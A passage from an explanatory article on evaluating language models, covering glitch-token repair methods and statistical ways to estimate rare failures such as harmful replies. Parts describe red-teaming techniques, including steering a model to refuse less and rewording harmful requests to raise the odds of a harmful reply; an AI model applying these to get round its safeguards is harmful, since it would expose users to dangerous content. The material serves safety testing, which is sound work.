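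Here *N*<sub>fixed</sub> is the number of prompts that originally failed and now pass, *N*<sub>broken</sub> is the number that originally passed and now fail, *m*<sub>+</sub> is the total number that originally passed, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. A replacement must score above 0.05.

Suppose a token originally passes 4 of the 12 prompts, and two possible replacements each add two tokens. One fixes seven prompts but breaks one, so it passes ten and scores 0.08. The other fixes five and breaks none, so it passes nine but scores 0.41. GlitchPatch chooses the second because the formula penalizes breaking a prompt that worked more than leaving a failing one unrepaired. The formula can't score a replacement for a token that fails all 12 prompts, so GlitchPatch leaves those tokens unchanged. They make up only about 0.1 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

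Tang and colleagues compared the four repair methods on ten models. They also tested five models for accuracy on the three practical tasks mentioned earlier (questions, copying and code), and three models for unsafe replies to harmful requests containing glitch tokens.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, of 1.58 million | Accuracy on practical tasks | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
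| No repair | – | – | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 46.8% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 51.9% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 57.9% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 67.8% | 6.1% |

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of glitch tokens from 14.9 to 2.3 percent of the vocabulary. Its advantage comes largely from its search. In Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 87.5 percent of glitch tokens, but 73.8 percent when limited to searching pieces from each token's own merge history.

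Several researchers developed both GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch, and they ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. GlitchCleaner's 713 broken tokens are surprising because its gate should stay closed for normal tokens. Tang and colleagues suggest that the adapter may be slightly active on other tokens, but that doesn't fit the design Fan and colleagues describe.

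GlitchPatch fixed 85 percent of glitch tokens on the short tests, but the models still got about a third of the practical tasks wrong. Some of these tasks may be hard even without glitch tokens.

About 12.5 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B stayed unrepaired.

| Reason | Share of all glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| No other way to split the token | 5.0% |
| Best replacement did not score above 0.05 | 5.6% |
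| Replacement passed every earlier stage but failed the final test | 1.7% |
| Token failed all 12 original prompts | 0.1% |
| Replacement failed confirmation | 0.1% |

Tokens that cannot be split another way need a repair inside the model. Tokens with more alternative splits were easier to fix, with a success rate of 85 percent for those with one to three alternatives and 99 percent for those with more than 50.

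Building the table of replacements took between 22 minutes and about two hours per model on eight graphics processors. Using it slowed replies by less than 0.1 percent on average. The method requires changing the token numbers before they reach the model, which an ordinary customer of a closed model can't do because the service tokenises the text itself.

### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

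The best of several repairs can look better than it is. Suppose eight replacements each have an even chance of passing any prompt. The chance that a particular one passes at least nine of 12 is 7.3 percent, but the chance that at least one of the eight does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.073)^8 \approx 0.45$$

if the results are independent. A developer who reports the winner's score on those same prompts will often report luck. Testing the winner on new prompts removes this bias, provided the developer doesn't keep trying other replacements until one passes. This is why GlitchPatch goes back to the original token if the chosen replacement fails confirmation.

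The final test also needs its own prompts, because the confirmation prompts have already influenced which repairs the developer keeps. GlitchPatch stored a replacement for 89.2 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, but only 87.5 percent passed the final test, so the first figure slightly overstates how many were repaired.

The gap can be much larger when a repair involves training. Fan and colleagues trained the GlitchCleaner adapter with the same prompt wording they used to detect glitch tokens, and reported repairing 95.1 percent of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Tang and colleagues measured 68.1 percent for the same model and method, but they set up the adapter themselves and required the model to pass all three tasks, so prompt wording can't explain the whole difference. Still, the higher figure mostly measures how well the adapter learned its training task.

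The final test should include the failure that the repair is meant to prevent. GlitchCleaner fixed more glitch tokens than GlitchEdit, but models repaired with it gave more unsafe replies (15.6 percent against 8.8 percent). Someone who compared the two repairs only on repetition, spelling and counting would choose the wrong one for protecting a safety filter.

### Re-testing inputs that already worked

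For GlitchPatch, zero broken normal tokens follows from the construction. Let *T*(*x*) be the tokeniser's output for text *x*, and *R* the replacement step. If the text contains no token from the replacement table, then

$$R(T(x)) = T(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(y \mid R(T(x))) = P(y \mid T(x))$$

for every reply *y*, because the same model receives the same input. The test of normal tokens gives each one to the model in a short prompt that triggers no replacement, so the answer at temperature 0 has to stay the same. A non-zero result would mean that there was a bug in the program.

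This guarantee doesn't cover normal text next to a replaced token. To test the effect on such text, Tang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to write 500 sentences for each of three models. Each sentence contained a repaired token and came with a question about something else in the sentence. With GlitchPatch, six of the 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so the replacements hardly affected answers about the surrounding text.

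The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks that the model could already do with a glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, about a fifth of the glitch tokens failed only the counting task. If a replacement fixed the counting but made the model misspell the token, this wouldn't count as a regression, because the token was already on the list of failures. The three checks in step 3 make this less likely, and a tester can look for it directly by comparing the results of each task before and after the repair.

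General benchmarks are a weak test of a repair this narrow. Tang and colleagues ran four of them on ten models, for 31,640 question-and-model pairs, and the average score changed by 0.008 percentage points. But GlitchPatch changed the input in only 489 of those pairs, where five answers improved and two got worse. The other pairs could not have revealed a problem. Selecting the questions that trigger the repair and reporting their results separately is more informative.

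Repairs that change the model's parameters or internal activity need a wider test, since they may affect inputs without glitch tokens. Testing every normal token in the vocabulary is a good start, and testing a sample of ordinary requests from real use can reveal problems that single-token tests miss.

### Repeating the test after each change

A replacement table is specific to one version of one model. Further training can change which tokens the model handles well, so the pieces that worked before may no longer be the best choice. A new tokeniser may assign the old token numbers to different strings. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend rebuilding the table after any change to the weights or the tokeniser. The rebuilding can happen before the new version goes into service.

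Changing the tokeniser can also remove some failures and leave others. GPT-4's tokeniser splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp". These are all common tokens, and according to *SmartyHeaderCode*, GPT-4 has no trouble with them. But " davidjl" was still a single token, as Willison noted in June 2023, and GPT-4 misread it. Someone who tested only " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous glitch token, would have thought the new tokeniser had solved the problem.

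### Patching a string and removing the cause

OpenAI didn't explain the apparent patch to ChatGPT that Rumbelow and Watkins noticed in February 2023. The company may have stopped ChatGPT's tokeniser from producing the known glitch tokens, which would have been quick and let the model read the strings normally. A filter on a few strings would have looked much the same to outside observers.

A quick patch is reasonable while a developer works on something better. OpenAI also used a stopgap, telling Codex not to mention goblins until a later model could benefit from cleaner training data. But patching only the published examples can make the whole problem look solved. The vocabulary may contain hundreds of similar entries, and the patch may not carry over to another service that uses the same model.

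Testers can check whether a developer has patched only the reported strings by keeping some failing strings private. For example, someone who finds 20 usernames from the same forum that cause failures could report ten and hold back the rest. If the reported ten start to work and the others still fail, the developer has probably patched individual strings. If all 20 work, a broader repair is more likely, though the developer may have found the other ten independently. In both cases, all 20 strings should stay in the test set, since the failure may return in a later version.

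## Estimating how often rare failures occur

After fixing the known failures, a developer can run a large ordinary test and find no others. This result puts an upper limit on how common the remaining failures can be, but a service with many users could stay under that limit and still have many failures. A tighter estimate requires far more trials or some information about where the failures are.

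### The bound after a clean test

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests, and a tester draws *n* requests independently from the same distribution. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, the tester asks at what rate such a result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

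If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 such trials the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail 300,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, or ten failures a day for the same service, the tester needs about 300 million trials without a failure.

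A single failure raises the bound by more than half. The tester now needs the rate at which a test would have a 5 percent chance of producing at most one failure:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{4.7}{n}$$

With one failure in 10,000 trials, the best single estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the upper bound is 4.7 in 10,000. To allow for one failure and still show a rate below 3 in 10,000, a tester needs about 15,800 trials.

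Developers have to set the test plan before they start testing. If the true failure rate is 3/*n*, each test of *n* trials has a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. A developer who repeats the test 20 times without changing the model has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one test with no failures, so reporting only that test would be worthless.

Both bounds also assume independent trials. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts with 100 replies each. If a faulty prompt fails every time, the repeats add nothing, so the tester has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 percent. Repeats help much more if a faulty prompt fails only occasionally. If it fails in 1 percent of replies, 100 replies have a 63 percent chance of revealing the fault, and the bound on the overall failure rate is about 4.7 in 10,000, not far from the 3 in 10,000 for independent trials. A tester who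 doesn't know which case applies should use the number of prompts as the number of trials.

The second case is common in language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. With only one reply per request, the two models would have looked about equally safe.

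### Importance sampling

A tester can get by with fewer trials by testing mostly on inputs that are likely to fail, then correcting for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in real use, *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test, and *f*(*x*) equal to 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\, f(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

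Suppose a string occurs in one message in a million, and the model fails on half of the messages that contain it. The tester writes 1,000 messages and puts the string in 500 of them. Messages with the string are 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each one gets a weight of 1/500,000, or 0.000002. If 250 of them fail, the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in 2 million, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 6 million messages for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

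Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the error:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here *r* is the share of test inputs that fail. The term χ² is zero if the test makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor, and it grows as the factors differ more. In the example, *r* is 0.25 and χ² is zero, so the relative variance is 0.003 and the typical error is 5.5 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 670 million messages to be as precise.

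The second term is the weak point. Suppose the model also fails every time it sees another string, unknown to the tester, which occurs in one message in 100,000. The true failure rate is 21 times the tester's estimate. The 500 messages without the first string are ordinary messages, so there is a 0.5 percent chance that the second string turns up among them. If it does, that failure gets a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 190 times the true rate. The average over many repeated tests would be right, as the theory predicts, but 99.5 percent of testers would get the same low figure and have no reason to doubt it.

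### A test on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model output a particular token. They called this problem low probability estimation. They tested the methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers, for which they could also find the answer by brute force. The models always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

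They used eight kinds of random input, including English words, Spanish words, hexadecimal digits, and Python code that ends in a colon, and drew every token independently of the others. For each kind, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get reference values, then usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model roughly 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

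Two of the methods used importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more common at each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together.

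The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so they don't require finding an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final vector for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent.

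The recombination in QLD can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an output requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large in one input out of 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have a large first part and about ten have a large second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 produce the output. The estimated probability is therefore one in a million, from only 10,000 runs. This estimate assumes that the two parts are independent. If they are always large together, the true probability is one in 1,000, and if they never are, it is zero.

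Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the loss penalizes underestimates more. The table gives the averages over the eight kinds of input. The first row shows the best possible score when every token gets the same estimate, which stands in for ordinary sampling.

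| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. ITGIS was the best method in the one-layer model and MHIS in the two larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. None of the methods was precise, though. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low.

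These scores also rely on information that a real tester wouldn't have. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The adjustment turned zeros into small positive numbers, which makes any method that often finds nothing look better than it is.

Importance sampling can be unworkable, even in principle. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code isn't feasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

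### Importance sampling for rare replies

The same idea works when the input is fixed and the rare event is a bad reply. The tester samples replies from a second model that gives bad replies more often, and weights each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. Angell and colleagues make the second model by steering the target model. They take the difference between the target model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and add it to the model's activity while it writes, which makes it refuse less often.

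The weight of a reply is a product with one factor for each token, so small differences compound quickly. If the steered model makes each token of a 200-token reply 5 percent more probable, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times more probable. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by blending the steered model with the original. They also switch back to the original after the first few tokens, which makes every later factor 1.

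With 500 to 1,000 replies per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. They left out requests with no harmful replies among the 10,000 ordinary ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are much lower, including one of five in a trillion.

The researchers also used the method to measure how much the wording of a request affects the chance of a harmful reply. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewording. So a precise estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to how the model responds when other users word the same request differently.

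Yang and colleagues go further and retrain the second model. They reward a signal that tends to accompany the failure, such as the probability of a particular token, and penalise the model for drifting from the original. This needs no examples of the failure, which would be hard to collect for an event that happens once in 100 million replies.

They tested the method mainly on a simple event, the appearance of a chosen token *v* somewhere in the reply, because its probability can be measured in another way. Instead of waiting for the token to appear, the tester adds up the probability that the model gave it at each position until it first appears:

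$$\hat p = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(v \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{\ell-1}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}]$$

Anyone who can see a model's probabilities can estimate how often it writes a given token by adding up that token's probability at each position in a reply. If the probability is one in 10 billion at each of 50 positions, a single reply gives an estimate of five in a billion. This method doesn't work for failures that can't be identified by a single token.

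For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the retrained model was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. In GPT-2 small, with 128 replies per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. That is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in 10 million from one in a billion. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the training signals suited the events unusually well.

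Yang and colleagues also explain why a tester can't check for missed failures by looking at the weights. If retraining makes one route to the failure common and ignores another, nearly all the sampled failures will come from the first route, and their weights will look reassuringly even. A failure from the second route would have a huge weight, but the tester would see it only if they happened to sample that failure.

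### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The method dates from 1951, and researchers have used it to estimate how often self-driving systems fail, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). The tester needs a score *s*(*x*) that rises as an input gets closer to failure, and chooses levels *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *L*<sub>K</sub>, where the failure begins. With *L*<sub>0</sub> set below every possible score,

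$$P(s(x) \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

Suppose two simulated cars pass within 10 metres of each other in 1 run out of 100. In 1 out of 100 of those runs they pass within 1 metre, and in 1 out of 100 of those they collide, so the probability of a collision is one in a million. With 10,000 runs at each of the three levels, about 100 reach the next, so 30,000 runs give a fair estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 3 million runs for a good chance of seeing at least one collision.

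To get 10,000 runs at the second level, the tester copies the 100 runs that reached it and alters each copy at random, rejecting any change that drops the run back below the level. If the tester makes too few changes, the copies stay too similar and the estimate depends on very few distinct cases.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied multilevel splitting to neural networks. One network predicted whether two vehicles would collide, and was small enough that other researchers had proved which of 500 safety properties it could violate. It could violate 172. Multilevel splitting found a violation of every one, whereas testing 10 billion random inputs per property missed the eight rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling. A language model would take much longer to test, because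 altering each of 10,000 inputs 1,000 times requires about 10 million runs of the network at every level.

Text can't change gradually, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, alter the model's final internal vector instead of its input. Their measure is the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. They tested this on the same models and inputs as Wu and Hilton. Their loss stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they didn't need to adjust the estimates first.

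Without the adjustment, both forms of importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did best in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better than splitting because it usually overestimates. A developer might reasonably prefer QLD's bias when deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough, but not when deciding which of many faults to investigate first.

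Errors in the reference values make these rankings less reliable. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, which gives a typical error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu found that the methods' errors were considerably larger. A more basic problem is that some of the altered vectors may not correspond to any text, so the method could count failures that no input can cause. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method from a group including Hilton that uses no sampling to estimate how often rare outputs occur, though so far only for networks with random, untrained weights.

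In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to whole replies as the model writes them. They periodically move more of the sampling budget to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure. They judge this from the model's internal activity, so they don't have to train a second model. If the internal signal doesn't rise before a particular kind of failure, the method has little advantage over ordinary sampling.

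*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for the same problem, in which a score guides a random walk through complete replies. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their token events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000. They suggest that small changes to a reply rarely lead from one isolated group of failures to another.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

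A tester can also measure how likely each request is to produce a failure and extrapolate to a larger number of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood the elicitation probability. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a single trial, but it is more dangerous than a request with a probability of one in a billion. The highest probabilities in a small test therefore help predict failures across more requests, even if no failure occurred during the test.

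Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how these values grow. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a high score falls along a straight line. If *Q*<sub>ψ</sub>(*n*) is the score exceeded by one request in *n*, then

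$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 above 10<sup>−4</sup>. Ignoring its minus sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value, when the number of requests goes from 100 to 1,000. The line implies the same proportional fall for every further tenfold increase. The exponent is then 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 requests should produce the failure about once in 60 attempts.

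Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In the main experiments, a failure meant replying with one fixed harmful sentence, because the probability of that sentence can be calculated directly, without sampling thousands of replies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

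| Forecast | Error with the top ten scores | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one failure, with one reply per request | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. But 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. The average error for forecasts of the highest probability fell by about 0.7 when the number of test requests rose from 100 to 1,000. The method is safer than the bell curve because it gave too low a figure 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

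The forecasts of the third kind extended to 500,000 requests. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled replies and checked them for a keyword from the harmful instructions, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The average error was only 0.17, but the substances in this experiment had higher elicitation probabilities, which are easier to measure.

The method assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the test is large enough for its top ten scores to lie on the line. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Nobody has checked a forecast over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 test requests to a billion.

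One practical difficulty was the cost of measuring elicitation probabilities, and importance sampling reduces it. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 percent of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. If *F*(τ) is the share of requests with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

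For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests does so is 63 percent. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The split was random and each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Holding out whole topics would better test whether the predictions work for new kinds of requests.

### A trigger that the sample never contained

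Suppose a model has one untrained token that makes it fail every time, and the token appears in one request in 10 million. A tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 random requests. The chance that any of them contains the token is one in 10,000, so the tester would almost certainly see only ordinary requests.

Among these, suppose one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−12</sup> and one in 1,000 above 10<sup>−10</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a sixth, from 12 to 10, with this tenfold increase in requests. If the forecast extends that trend, six more tenfold increases bring the exponent to 3.35, so the worst of a billion requests is predicted to fail about once in 2,200 attempts. The forecast probabilities for all billion requests add up to well under one expected failure. But about 100 of the requests contain the token, and all of them fail.

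A test of 100,000 requests would still miss the token 99 percent of the time. The line through the top ten scores describes how ordinary requests vary, and the requests with the token are a separate group that doesn't lie on it. Nobody could tell from the other 1,000 scores that this group exists.

Multilevel splitting has the same difficulty. It needs inputs that come closer and closer to failing, but a message either contains the token or doesn't. A string that differs by one letter is usually split into ordinary tokens, and the model handles it normally. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures confined to a region of very small probability. Importance sampling works well if the tester already knows the token and includes it in the test. Otherwise it fails as it did in the example of the second string.

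The simple bound remains valid. If the tester draws one reply to each of the 1,000 requests and none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and the true rate of about one in 10 million is well below that. The bound holds because it makes no assumption about how failures are distributed among the requests, which is also why it is so loose.

A tester can get a better estimate by dividing the inputs into groups and handling each separately:

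$$p = \sum_g P(g)\, P(\text{failure} \mid g)$$

A vocabulary check, or one of the searches described earlier, identifies the groups of inputs that are likely to fail. If the model fails on all 50 test messages that contain a particular token, and one in 10 million past messages contains it, the token contributes about one failure per 10 million messages. This estimate takes 50 runs of the model, because counting a string in past messages doesn't require running the model.

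For all other inputs, the tester still depends on ordinary trials. After 300,000 trials without a failure, those inputs could still contribute up to one failure in 100,000, a hundred times as much as the token.

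## Deciding what a test allows one to claim about rare inputs

A model that handles 99.9 percent of its test inputs correctly may still fail every time on one kind of input. Suppose two models each copy a million prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies, and one in 1,000 is for a particular rare drug.

| | Prescriptions | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other drugs | 999,000 | 0 | 999 |
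| The rare drug | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both models are 99.9 percent accurate, but model A gets the prescription wrong for every patient who takes the rare drug. In a specialist clinic where one in ten prescriptions was for that drug, model A's accuracy would fall to 90 percent and model B's would stay at 99.9 percent.

A random test of 2,000 prescriptions would contain only about two for the rare drug, so a tester who suspects a problem with it can learn far more from 300 prescriptions for that drug alone.

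### A failure rate depends on the inputs

Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other.

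Such differences can be large in driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes a study of human drivers in 50 US urban areas by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. On roads other than freeways, drivers were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston. A national average would overstate the risk in Boston and understate it in Memphis, each by a factor of three. A driverless car that matched this average would therefore be less safe than human drivers in Boston, but safer than those in Memphis.

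To describe the inputs behind a failure rate, a tester has to state which conditions occurred and how often each one did. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving in the same city. If a car failed only in difficult situations, the change from winter to summer alone would cut its failure rate by about a third.

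The description can be quite specific. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of city driving by day in dry weather, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. For a language model, the equivalent would include the language, length and source of the messages, the system prompt, the temperature and the exact version of the model.

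Results for separate groups can show differences that the average hides. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes a study of 50 million miles of Waymo's driving from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall, 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small.

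The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers also depends on the type of crash. In an earlier release of Waymo's own data, its cars had 8 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 198 over the same distance. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 44 and 76.

Dividing the data into more groups leaves fewer cases in each, and with enough groups some will look bad by chance. Testers should therefore choose the groups before they see the results and report the number of cases in each.

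### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, which is called out-of-distribution detection, and pass them to a person or a simpler system. A typical detector scores each input, for example by how improbable the text is under the model or how far the model's internal vector for it lies from those of familiar examples, and flags inputs whose score passes a threshold.

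When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose one request in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the ordinary ones. In a million requests, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Raising the detector's threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more unfamiliar requests through.

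A detector for unfamiliar inputs can also flag inputs that cause no failure and miss ones that do. GPT-J copied all 100 of the nonsense strings in the 2023 experiment, although a detector might well have flagged every one. Three dashes caused unexpected behaviour in Claude Opus 5, but they are common in text, so a detector based only on the words would probably have missed them. Developers also have to set the detector's threshold using the unusual examples they have, which may be nothing like the ones that arrive later.

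If the detector is a learned system, it may fail on the same inputs as the model. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Using several programs together helps, but much less than it would if they failed independently.

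It can be difficult to measure how well a detector works in service. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that overrides a car's planned action when it classifies the action as unsafe. If the monitor brakes and the car doesn't crash, that doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

The records also need to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" could also mean four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

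### Tests that developers have already used

Once developers have used a test to find and fix faults, passing the same test is weak evidence that few faults remain. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate faults, each affecting one input in a million, so its failure rate is one in 1,000. A test of 10,000 inputs reveals about ten of them. The developers fix those perfectly, run the same test again and see no failures, although about 990 faults remain.

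990 faults remain, and the failure rate is 9.9 in 10,000, more than three times the upper limit of 3 in 10,000 that the 3/*n* bound would give. A fresh sample of 10,000 inputs would reveal about ten more failures.

Repairs rarely work perfectly. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, which may be worse, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. They cite evidence that in some large systems, after enough fixes, another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the software version tested.

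Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In one military-style command system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures increased only 3.6-fold. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

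Old tests can still show whether a known fault has returned, but to support a claim about the failure rate, developers need new inputs from the same distribution after each round of changes.

### Driving tests and the freeway ban

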